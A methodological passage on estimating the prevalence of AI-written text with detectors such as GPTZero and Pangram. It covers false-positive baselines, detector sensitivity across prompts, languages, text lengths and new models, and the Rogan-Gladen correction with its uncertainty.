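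The main classifier was GPTZero, which rates its confidence in each label as low, medium or high. GPTZero's company provided free access. Isley and colleagues repeated the analysis with Pangram. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay, under strict and loose definitions of a flag.

| Year | GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" |
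|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 65.9% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 75.6% | 45.9% | 63.0% |

Under the strict definitions, the two classifiers wrongly flagged 0.8% and 0.3% of applicants from before ChatGPT, on average. Isley and colleagues wanted a rate below 1%. They tried six combinations of label and confidence on the full set of essays, and only the two strict definitions met that target. Counting "mixed" labels raised the rate to between about 5% and 12%.

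The false-positive rate has to refer to the same unit as the estimate. Pangram labelled 2.8% of individual essays from 2022 "AI" or "mixed". With five essays per applicant and independent mistakes, about 13% of applicants would have at least one false flag, close to the 11.9% in the table.

For 2025, GPTZero's loose definition flagged about 20 percentage points more applicants than its strict one. False positives can explain only about 5 of those points. The rest presumably comes mostly from applicants who used AI for part of an essay, or whose use GPTZero detected with less confidence. The choice of label also affects the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of applicants with an essay that Pangram labelled "AI" rose from 35% to 46%, but the share with either an "AI" or a "mixed" label fell slightly. This may be because applicants who had been using AI for part of an essay began using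 it for all of it.

All four rates were higher in 2022 than in the two previous years, and the jump in Pangram's loose rate from 7.2% to 11.9% is too large to be chance. The deadline that year was 1 December, one day after ChatGPT's launch, and Isley and colleagues assume that no applicant had used a language model. But some applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, or the essays may have changed in some other way. If AI use caused the increase, 2022 should not be part of the baseline. Dropping it would lower GPTZero's strict rate from 0.8% to about 0.6%, which makes no practical difference to an estimate of 56%.

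The essay questions also stayed nearly the same over the six years compared, though one changed substantially in 2023. Excluding that essay lowers the 2025 figure from 56.1% to 50.4%, partly because each applicant then has one fewer essay that could be flagged.

In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and especially for international applicants, but applicants with flagged essays were less likely to get in. After adjusting for about 400 other characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimate that each flagged essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points in total for a typical applicant who used AI. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this estimated effect.

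The team gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI, to see whether they could recognise AI writing. If shown one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the one labelled AI about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. This part of the study depends on GPTZero being right, since nobody knows who wrote those essays.

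### Writers working in a second language

False positives are most controversial when they fall on people who write in a second language. In a 2023 experiment, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The gap can't be attributed to language alone, because the non-native speakers were writing for an English proficiency exam and the other group were schoolchildren.

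*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech with three detectors and found no systematic bias. The simplest detector, which looks only at which words a text contains, flagged 8.7% of 450 essays by non-native speakers and 6.2% of 450 by native speakers, a gap that chance could explain. The non-native essays were less predictable to a language model. Learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes text more predictable. They also make spelling and grammar mistakes, which make it less predictable, and in Czech, which has complicated word endings, the mistakes had the larger effect.

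The largest baseline of this kind comes from Wordvice, an editing company. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice between 2018 and 2022, and on the versions its editors returned. One of the three researchers works for the company. The full collection runs to 2025. About half of its documents were academic papers, and more than a third were for admissions applications.

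| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Model-based, untrained | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+ | Model-based, untrained | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| DiVeye | Model-based, untrained | 2.1% | 0.9% |
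| BiScope | Model-based, untrained | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Model-based, untrained | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Model-based, untrained | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |

These numbers are a poor guide to how well the detectors could perform. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for any detector. For the log-likelihood detector, that meant flagging every text whose tokens had an average log-probability above −5. Al Ali and colleagues, using a different language model, measured an average of about −3 for the American eighth-graders' essays, so the detector would probably have flagged nearly all native speakers' essays as well.

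The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also hard to interpret. Low Binoculars ratios indicate AI text, but the published conversion formula turns a higher ratio into a higher AI score. Unless the team inverted the ratio, they flagged the texts with the most human-like ratios. The main text also gives different rates for the same years, such as 88.3% for RADAR instead of 75.8%.

Comparing documents before and after editing is more informative, because the two versions have the same content. After a human editor polished the English, MAGE flagged less than half as many documents as before, while Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more. A false-positive rate measured on rough drafts may therefore be too high or too low for published papers, depending on the detector. The study tested no commercial products, and without a native-speaker comparison group it can't show whether the detectors are biased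 against non-native writers.

Newer commercial classifiers do much better on writing by people who speak English as a second language. Emi and Spero, who built Pangram, report no false positives on 91 English exam essays they had kept out of its training data, none on 3,907 essays by school-age learners, and a rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by university students in Asia. Their training pool included 165,000 texts by second-language writers. Isley and colleagues, who don't work for a detector company, found that false-positive rates were no higher for international applicants, or for applicants who submitted English test scores, than for other applicants.

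Short texts may still be a problem. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap in false positives between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI text. A survey that compares groups of writers should measure a baseline false positive rate for each group, since a difference in these rates can look like a difference in AI use.

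### How the baseline can mislead

A false-positive rate measured on one genre may be useless for another. Al Ali and colleagues tested a simple word-based detector that had a false-positive rate of 1.0% on Czech texts of the kind it had trained on, mostly from newspapers and magazines. It flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, and 82.1% of those from 2023 to 2025. Someone who assumed the 1% rate would conclude that language models had written about four-fifths of the new abstracts. But the share flagged rose by only about 2 percentage points between the old abstracts and the new ones, which is small enough to be chance.

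Better classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard benchmark. On webpages from before 2022, it then flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

Companies train classifiers on human text from before language models became common, and researchers take their baselines from the same supply. Huang and colleagues point out that there is little alternative, because nobody can guarantee that text posted online since 2022 is entirely human. If a classifier has learned that particular old documents are human, its false-positive rate will be lower on them than on new documents. Researchers will then count some new human writing as AI text and overestimate AI use.

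This can happen even when the classifier has never seen the exact documents. Emi and Spero left email out of Pangram's training data and tested it on messages from Enron, the energy company. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of them. After they trained it on most of the Enron emails, it made no mistakes on 1,000 held-out ones, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. A researcher who used the Enron collection as a baseline for other companies' email would underestimate the false positive rate.

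One way around this is to use old documents that the classifier's makers could not have obtained. *Scanning for Pangram errors* tested Pangram on scans of 45 old books that had no digital edition. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and flagged four. In all four, the AI program that converted the scans into text had invented tables. With no real mistakes in 8,029 segments, the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 4 in 10,000, although segments from the same book are not independent. The test is good evidence that Pangram doesn't simply memorise old books, but it can't exclude the subtler effect seen with the Enron emails, because Pangram had trained on plenty of other books. Private documents such as admissions essays are also unavailable to classifier makers, and are closer to what a survey might study.

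Some text in the baseline may come from early language models or AI writing tools. Wordvice, for example, allowed its editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors. Counting such text as human makes the measured false-positive rate too high and the later estimate of AI use too low.

Visokay and colleagues checked how much early AI text distorts the baseline on the web, using the 20,100 pages from before ChatGPT that they had run through Pangram 4. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of these pages, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593. In a separate test on text known to be AI-written, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of what Open Pangram caught, so if the 1,593 pages had been early AI text, Pangram 4 should have flagged about 1,500 of them. Nearly all of Open Pangram's flags were therefore mistakes, and early AI text was too rare to distort the baseline.

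## Estimating how much AI text the classifier misses

A classifier's misses are harder to measure than its false positives. Researchers can measure false positives on documents from before ChatGPT's launch, which people almost certainly wrote, but they have no documents from the same collection that they can be sure language models wrote. Isley and colleagues measured false positives on three years of old admissions essays, but concluded that they could not meaningfully estimate misses because they didn't know which applicants had used AI. They pointed instead to earlier tests on fully AI-written text.

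Running a second classifier doesn't establish how much AI text the first one missed. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, GPTZero gave a different label to about a fifth of the articles that Pangram labeled as AI, but either classifier could have been wrong about them. Most surveys therefore use the sensitivity measured on a test set, whose models, prompts and genres may differ from those the surveyed writers used.

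### RAID, a test set from 2024

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, then the largest test set of this kind. They had 11 language models write counterparts to human documents in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. The set has more than six million texts, including deliberately altered versions. They tuned 12 detectors to flag 5% of the human documents. On unaltered AI text, Originality.ai caught 85%, Binoculars 80% and GPTZero 67%.

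These averages depend heavily on which models are in the test. GPTZero caught 99% of the texts from ChatGPT and 97% of those from GPT-4, but only 25% of those from the basic version of the open model MPT, which has no chat training. A survey of documents written mostly with ChatGPT would greatly overestimate how much AI text GPTZero missed if it assumed the average catch rate of 67%.

RAID's newest models date from 2023, and all its texts are in English, so its detection rates are a poor guide to how much AI text a classifier catches in 2026. Its human documents are still useful for measuring false positives. *Synthetic Sources?* describes a test that combined 200 human texts from RAID with 200 new AI texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers suspected newer models might be harder to detect. Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 AI texts, which puts the miss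 rate below about 1.5%. But the models wrote all but the first four words of each text, and text written almost entirely by a model is the easiest kind of AI text to catch.

### Making a test set for the collection

A better approach is to take some of the surveyed documents from before ChatGPT's launch, leaving out any used to set the threshold, and have language models write or edit a version of each. Researchers should use the models that people were using in the period they are studying. If they know roughly how popular each model was, they can weight the results by popularity.

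The prompts should cover the different ways people use AI. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) describes a test set with three levels of AI involvement, built from human documents including BBC news articles and introductions to computer science papers. At the lowest level, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote a document sentence by sentence with minimal changes. At the next level, they were given the whole text and could restructure it. At the highest, they were given only a short opening and wrote the rest.

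Researchers need to clean the AI versions the same way as the surveyed documents, match their lengths, and use the same classifier version and threshold, as with the old documents used to measure false positives. They can also collect real examples, such as documents whose writers disclosed AI use, but people who disclose their AI use may use it differently from people who don't disclose it.

The result is a separate sensitivity $S_k$ for each kind of AI use. If $m_k$ is the share of AI documents in the collection that were produced in that way, the overall sensitivity is

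$$S=\sum_k m_k\,S_k$$

The shares $m_k$ are usually unknown, so researchers should report a range for $S$ based on several plausible mixes.

### Plain prompts and imitation

A 2026 test by Epoch AI shows how much the prompt can matter. It used 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 AI passages in the authors' styles and 297 from plain prompts.

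The table shows the share of AI passages that each classifier caught, counting a "Mixed" label as a miss.

| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, all genres | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Imitation, all genres | 90% | 89% | 82% |
| Imitation, fiction | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Imitation, blogs | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Imitation, scientific writing | 75% | 76% | 71% |

The three classifiers together made only three misses with plain prompts, but they missed about a quarter of the scientific passages, or slightly more, when the prompts asked for imitation. Both kinds of passage covered the same topics, so the difference must come from the prompts. Originality.ai was the only classifier to flag any human passages. It flagged 19 of the 495, and 16 of those were fiction.

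Pangram's miss rate also varied by model. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but only four of Claude's and five of GPT-5.5's. With so few passages, the true miss rate for Gemini could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. A researcher who used the plain-prompt result to survey scientific papers would assume that Pangram misses almost nothing. That may be nearly right if few scientists give a model samples of their own writing, but nobody knows how many do.

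### Rewritten text

Researchers often ask a model to improve an abstract they have already written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested whether classifiers detect such text, using 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract without the article, rewrote it with the full article for context, and wrote a new abstract from the article. The table shows the share of these versions that each classifier missed.

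| Original abstract | AI version | Missed by Pangram 3.2 | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 | Rewritten from abstract alone | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| 2013–15 | Rewritten with article | 19.9% | 54.6% |
| 2013–15 | Newly written | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| 2023–25 | Rewritten from abstract alone | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| 2023–25 | Rewritten with article | 17.9% | 48.8% |
| 2023–25 | Newly written | 2.7% | 14.9% |

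The rows for 2013–15 give the better estimate of the miss rate. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from those years but 14.9% of the originals from 2023–25, so some of the newer ones probably contained AI text before Gemini rewrote them. This would make the rewrites easier to detect and the measured miss rate too low. A test set should therefore start from documents written before ChatGPT.

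For the older abstracts, Pangram caught 64% of the versions in which a model rewrote the abstract alone and 97% of those in which it wrote a new one. If two-thirds of writers wanted a rewrite, in line with the share of editing requests in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, and the rest wanted a new abstract, Pangram would catch about 75%. If Pangram flags 16% of abstracts, language models could therefore have been involved in 16% to 25% of them, ignoring false positives.

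Pangram still caught most of the rewrites, even though the ideas and the first draft were human. One reason is that models tend to change the wording a lot. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then measured how much each revision differed from the draft.

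The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures vocabulary change by comparing how often each word occurs in two texts. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini's scored nearly three times as high as the students'. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. A classifier may therefore flag a text even if the writer asked only for light edits.

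Lightly edited text is still harder to detect than text written entirely by a model. In an 860-document sample from Desai and colleagues, six leading general-purpose models detected 96–99% of fully AI-written texts, but only 77–81% of texts in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas.

Some writers only ask a model for information or advice. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Just over half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. A classifier usually won't flag such essays, and a survey of AI text shouldn't count them, because people wrote the words. The survey therefore can't measure how many people consult a language model while writing.

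Some writers also run AI text through software sold to make it look human. When Karr and colleagues used one such tool, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the altered AI texts. Jabarian and Imas had earlier found that Pangram's error rates stayed near zero with a different tool, so the result depends on the tool and the version of the classifier. Few researchers can tell how common these tools are among the writers they survey. Those who can't should say that their estimates may leave out most disguised text.

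### Text that a person and a model wrote together

In most test sets, a model writes or rewrites a whole document in one go, but people often use a model for only some sentences or phrases. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* introduces AITDNA, a dataset that records this kind of writing. Its 99 participants wrote short essays, explanations and scientific texts in an editor that logged every change. They could ask one of five language models to continue the text or revise a passage, then accept or reject the result. The log shows which words came from the person and which from the model.

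The team discarded texts into which participants had pasted long passages from elsewhere, leaving 362 texts with an average of 459 words. Participants wrote 95 of these without AI. Across the whole dataset, models wrote about 51% of the words, and the average text switched between human and AI writing 23 times. Texts in one earlier dataset designed for finding such switches averaged fewer than three.

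The team counted a text as AI if a model had written at least half of it. The reported scores imply that about 214 texts met this threshold, and that Pangram detected roughly 97% of them and GPTZero 90%. Frequent switching between human and AI writing therefore did little to prevent the classifiers from detecting texts that were mostly AI.

Texts with less AI writing were much harder to detect. Of the other 148 texts, Pangram flagged 15.5%, or about 23. People had written 95 of the 148 without AI, which leaves about 53 with a smaller AI share. Pangram detected at most 43% of those 53, assuming all 23 flags fell on them. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 32% for GPTZero.

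The sensitivity therefore depends on what the survey counts. Pangram's sensitivity on AITDNA is about 97% if the survey counts texts that are at least half AI-written, but at most 86% if it counts texts with any AI writing. For GPTZero, the two figures are 90% and 78%.

Participants in AITDNA had about ten minutes for each text and had to use the model in three of their four tasks, so the mix of human and AI writing may differ from that in ordinary documents. AITDNA is most useful for showing how sensitivity varies with the share of AI text. To apply its results to a survey, researchers would need to know roughly how that share varies in their own collection.

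### Short texts

Sensitivity can fall quickly as texts get shorter. In a simple model, each word adds a little independent evidence about who wrote the text, so the gap between typical human and AI scores, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length. If the gap is 4 at 300 words, it is about 1.6 at 50 words. With the threshold set at each length to flag 1% of human texts, sensitivity falls from 95% at 300 words to 24% at 50 words.

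Real words are not independent and trained classifiers don't simply add up evidence, so the actual drop may be smaller or larger. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) tested detectors on essays of about 300 words, cut to as few as 50. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, every detector caught less AI text as the essays got shorter. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the AI texts that the detector missed averaged 177 words, while those it caught averaged 243. Pangram seems to work better on short text, since Jabarian and Imas found that its error rates were low even on most passages of 50 words or fewer.

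*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes that a detector should return "not enough text" for documents of any length at which it would miss too much AI writing. A survey would then exclude those documents from its estimate instead of counting them as human. Researchers who keep short documents should measure sensitivity separately for each range of lengths. If people start publishing shorter texts, overall sensitivity can fall even if the classifier and the language models stay the same.

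### Languages other than English

Many detectors work poorly outside English. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh, using human passages from before ChatGPT and AI passages from nine models. Five freely available detectors trained on English each caught at most 1.3% of the AI passages when their thresholds were reset to flag 1% of human Kazakh text in a calibration sample.

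Detectors that measure how predictable text is need an underlying language model that works well in the text's language. Binoculars caught 50.3% of the passages from four widely used models when it ran on one pair of models, but only 1.3% when it ran on another. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) suggests that training languages also limit the standard version of Binoculars, whose underlying model was trained mostly on English, German, Spanish and French. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only about 15% of the non-English AI text in their benchmark, so they used it only on English pages.

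Classifiers do much better when they are trained on the language they are tested on. *DetectRL-X* (2026) reports little difference between simple and complex languages when the test texts resemble the training texts, and one trained classifier scored above 99% at separating human from AI text in every language. The main obstacle therefore seems to be a lack of suitable training data rather than the languages themselves.

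A classifier trained on the right language can still miss text from models that were not in its training data. Ozaman's best detector caught 85.2% of Kazakh text from the models whose output it was trained on, but 61.3% from two other models built for Kazakh. This gap may matter little for a survey, because ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of chatbot traffic in Kazakhstan. Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing the test results, so both rates may be somewhat too high.

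A survey covering several languages should use a separate sensitivity for each. Otherwise, it will underestimate AI text in languages where the classifier misses more of it.

### New models and hidden growth

Sensitivity can also change suddenly when people switch to a new model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained each detector on one company's earlier models and tested it on that company's next model, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models had changed the most from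 that of their predecessors.

A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models, and detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's. Anyone surveying text from as far back as 2023 therefore needs to check the detector's sensitivity to text from old models as well as new ones.

In the same study, Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A very low false-positive rate is therefore not evidence that a classifier catches most AI text.

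Retraining on the new model helps, but can create other problems. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The combined detectors would be unacceptable for a journal judging individual authors, but could suit a survey, because researchers can measure how often they flag human text using abstracts from before ChatGPT and correct for it.

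If researchers don't correct for misses, their estimate of AI use will be too low unless false positives make up the difference. Falling sensitivity can also hide growth in AI use. Suppose the share of AI documents rises from 20% to 30% in a year, while a new language model cuts the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. If there are no false positives, the classifier flags 18% of documents in both years, and AI use appears not to have grown. Correcting both years with the old sensitivity of 90% would give 20% each time. To find the increase, researchers would have to measure sensitivity again on text from the models people used in the second year.

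## Turning a flagged share into an estimate of use

Once researchers have measured a classifier's false-positive rate and sensitivity, they can work out what prevalence would produce the flagged share they observed.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let $p$ be the prevalence, $f$ the flagged share, $F$ the false-positive rate and $S$ the sensitivity. AI documents make up a fraction $p$ of the collection, and the classifier flags a fraction $S$ of them. People wrote the remaining $1-p$, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction $F$ of those. Adding the two gives

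$$f = pS + (1-p)F = F + p(S-F)$$

The flagged share therefore equals $F$ in a collection with no AI text and rises in a straight line to $S$ in a collection of nothing else. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{f-F}{S-F}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen (1978) derived it for medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, because the share of people who test positive for a disease can be a bad estimate of the share who have it.

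Suppose a classifier flags 12% of a collection, and its false-positive rate is 2%. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share gives 10%. If the classifier catches 80% of AI documents, dividing by the difference between that rate and the false-positive rate gives an estimated AI share of 0.10/(0.80 − 0.02), or 12.8%. The table shows how the estimate changes if one of the error rates is different.

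| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Subtraction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 80% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 12% | 2% | 50% | 10% | 20.8% |
| 12% | 5% | 80% | 7% | 9.3% |

Sensitivity is easy to overestimate. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 89.9% of fully AI-written English text. But some of that text came from the dataset its makers had used to train it, and without those texts the figure fell to 72.5%. Using the lower figure in the example above would raise the estimate from 11.4% to 14.2%.

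### When subtraction gives a lower bound

Many studies only subtract the false-positive rate, because they have no good measure of sensitivity. The equation above shows what they get:

$$f-F = p(S-F)$$

If $F$ is correct, subtraction gives a lower bound on the true prevalence, apart from sampling error, because $S-F$ cannot be more than 1.

If the true false-positive rate is lower than the assumed one, subtraction removes too much, and the result is still a lower bound but a looser one. The full correction also underestimates use in this case. In the example, the prevalence would be 14.5%, not 12.8%, if the true false-positive rate were 0.5% instead of the assumed 2%.

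An assumed false-positive rate that is too low is worse, because it leaves some false positives in the estimate. At a sensitivity of 80%, if the true rate were 5%, the prevalence would be 9.3%, which is below the lower bound of 10%. At that sensitivity, the bound holds only if the true false-positive rate is below about 4.4%.

### Estimates below zero

If the classifier flags 1.5% of a collection and the assumed false-positive rate is 2%, the corrected estimate of prevalence is −0.6%. A negative estimate can easily occur by chance when there is little or no AI text. In a large sample, it more likely means that researchers measured the false-positive rate on the wrong kind of document.

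Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the error rates are incompatible with the flagged share, which must lie between $F$ and $S$. Researchers who try a range of plausible error rates should leave out combinations that don't meet this condition.

Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does when estimating how many people have antibodies to a disease. This is reasonable for a single published figure, but it biases averages upward, so researchers should average the estimates before replacing a negative result with zero. Suppose a collection contains no AI text, and chance makes the flagged share 1.5% one month and 2.5% the next. The corrected estimates are −0.6% and 0.6%, which average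 to zero. Replacing the negative estimate with zero before averaging gives 0.3%.

### How precise the estimate is

Three samples contribute chance error: the $n$ documents in the survey, the $n_0$ human documents used to measure $F$, and the $n_1$ AI documents used to measure $S$. The approximate variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{F(1-F)}{n_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{S(1-S)}{n_1}}{(S-F)^2}$$

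The term with $n$ is the sampling error in the flagged share. The term with $n_0$ is the uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which matters most when the collection is mainly human-written. The term with $n_1$ is the uncertainty in the sensitivity, which matters more as the share of AI text grows.

Suppose the example survey covered 10,000 documents, with 1,000 old human documents and 500 AI test documents. The three terms are then 10.6, 14.9 and 5.3 millionths. Their sum divided by 0.78² is about 50 millionths, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 0.71 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 11.4% to 14.2%. Treating the two error rates as exact would give 12.0% to 13.6%, which is too narrow.

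The largest source of uncertainty is the sample of human documents from before ChatGPT, so enlarging that sample is the best use of extra effort. Adding 3,000 documents to it would shrink the margin of error from 1.4 to 1.1 percentage points, while adding 30,000 documents to the survey would shrink it only to 1.2.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how a small validation sample can make a corrected estimate imprecise. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because it was measured on only 32 women without HIV.

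The simple interval can also fail in small samples, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes its performance as poor. If a classifier flags none of 300 old documents, for example, the formula treats the false-positive rate as zero, with no uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an improved version for a closely related problem, in which a language model makes mistakes when grading answers. Among other adjustments, it adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct result to each test sample. The rate for the 300 documents becomes 1 in 302, with a standard error of about the same size. In the example survey, which has larger samples, both intervals are 11.4% to 14.2%.

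Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of test documents between measuring the two error rates. In the example, the best split is about 2.4 human documents for each AI document. If sensitivity were 50%, the best split would be close to one to one.

These intervals cover only sampling error. The larger problem is often that the AI test documents may differ from the AI documents in the collection. Across the test sets that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram's sensitivity to English text with any AI involvement ranged from 66% to 100%. In the example, that range would put the prevalence anywhere from 10.2% to 15.6%, before allowing for sampling error.

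### When a classifier barely separates human and AI text

The correction divides by $S-F$, the gap between the two flagging rates, so a small gap magnifies errors. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of human documents and 20% of AI documents. A flagged share of 12% then implies a prevalence of 20%. If the true false-positive rate is 9%, the prevalence is 27%, and if it is 11%, the prevalence is 11%. With the better classifier from the earlier example, the same one-point error in either direction would leave the estimate between 11.7% and 13.9%.

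Statisticians call the gap between a classifier's true positive rate and its false positive rate Youden's $J$. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that an error in the assumed rates shifts the corrected estimate in proportion to $1/J$, and that the estimate's variance grows in proportion to $1/J^2$. Halving the gap therefore means that the same precision requires about four times as many documents. If the gap is small enough, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw flagged share.

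Comparisons between groups are especially unreliable if researchers use the same error rates for both. In one of Fiedler's simulations, an AI judge had a gap of 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on another's. Correcting both with shared error rates made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected. In a real test on biology questions, using shared error rates gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

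Assuming that a classifier is equally sensitive everywhere can reverse a comparison of AI use. Suppose language models helped write 20% of one company's reports and 25% of another's. The false-positive rate is 2% at both companies, but sensitivity is 80% at the first and 50% at the second, where staff mostly use models to edit their drafts. The classifier flags 17.6% of the first company's reports and 14.0% of the second's. If researchers correct for false positives but assume a sensitivity of 80% at both companies, they estimate shares of 20% and 15.4%, and wrongly conclude that the second company uses AI less.

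### The limit on any classifier

Better engineering can widen the gap only up to a point, because some texts could have come from either a person or a model. Suppose every document in a collection is written in one of three styles.

| Style | Share of human documents | Share of AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 10% |
| Polished | 25% | 30% |
| Formulaic | 5% | 60% |

A classifier that uses only style does best by flagging both polished and formulaic documents. It then flags 90% of AI documents and 30% of human ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. Flagging only formulaic documents lowers the false positive rate to 5%, but it also catches only 60% of AI documents, so the gap shrinks to 55 points.

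The maximum gap is the *total variation distance* between human and AI text. It is half the sum of the differences between the two shares for each kind of text, ignoring their signs. Here that is half of 60 + 5 + 55, or 60 points. For real writing, the sum would run over every possible text, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

Schnell gives the limit in terms of errors. If half the documents are human and half are AI, the lowest possible error rate for any classifier is

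$$R_{\text{best}}=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance. A classifier's actual error rate on such a collection is the average of its false-positive rate and its miss rate:

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(F+(1-S)\bigr)=\tfrac12\,\bigl(1-(S-F)\bigr)$$

This cannot be lower than $R_{\text{best}}$, so $S-F$ cannot be higher than TV.

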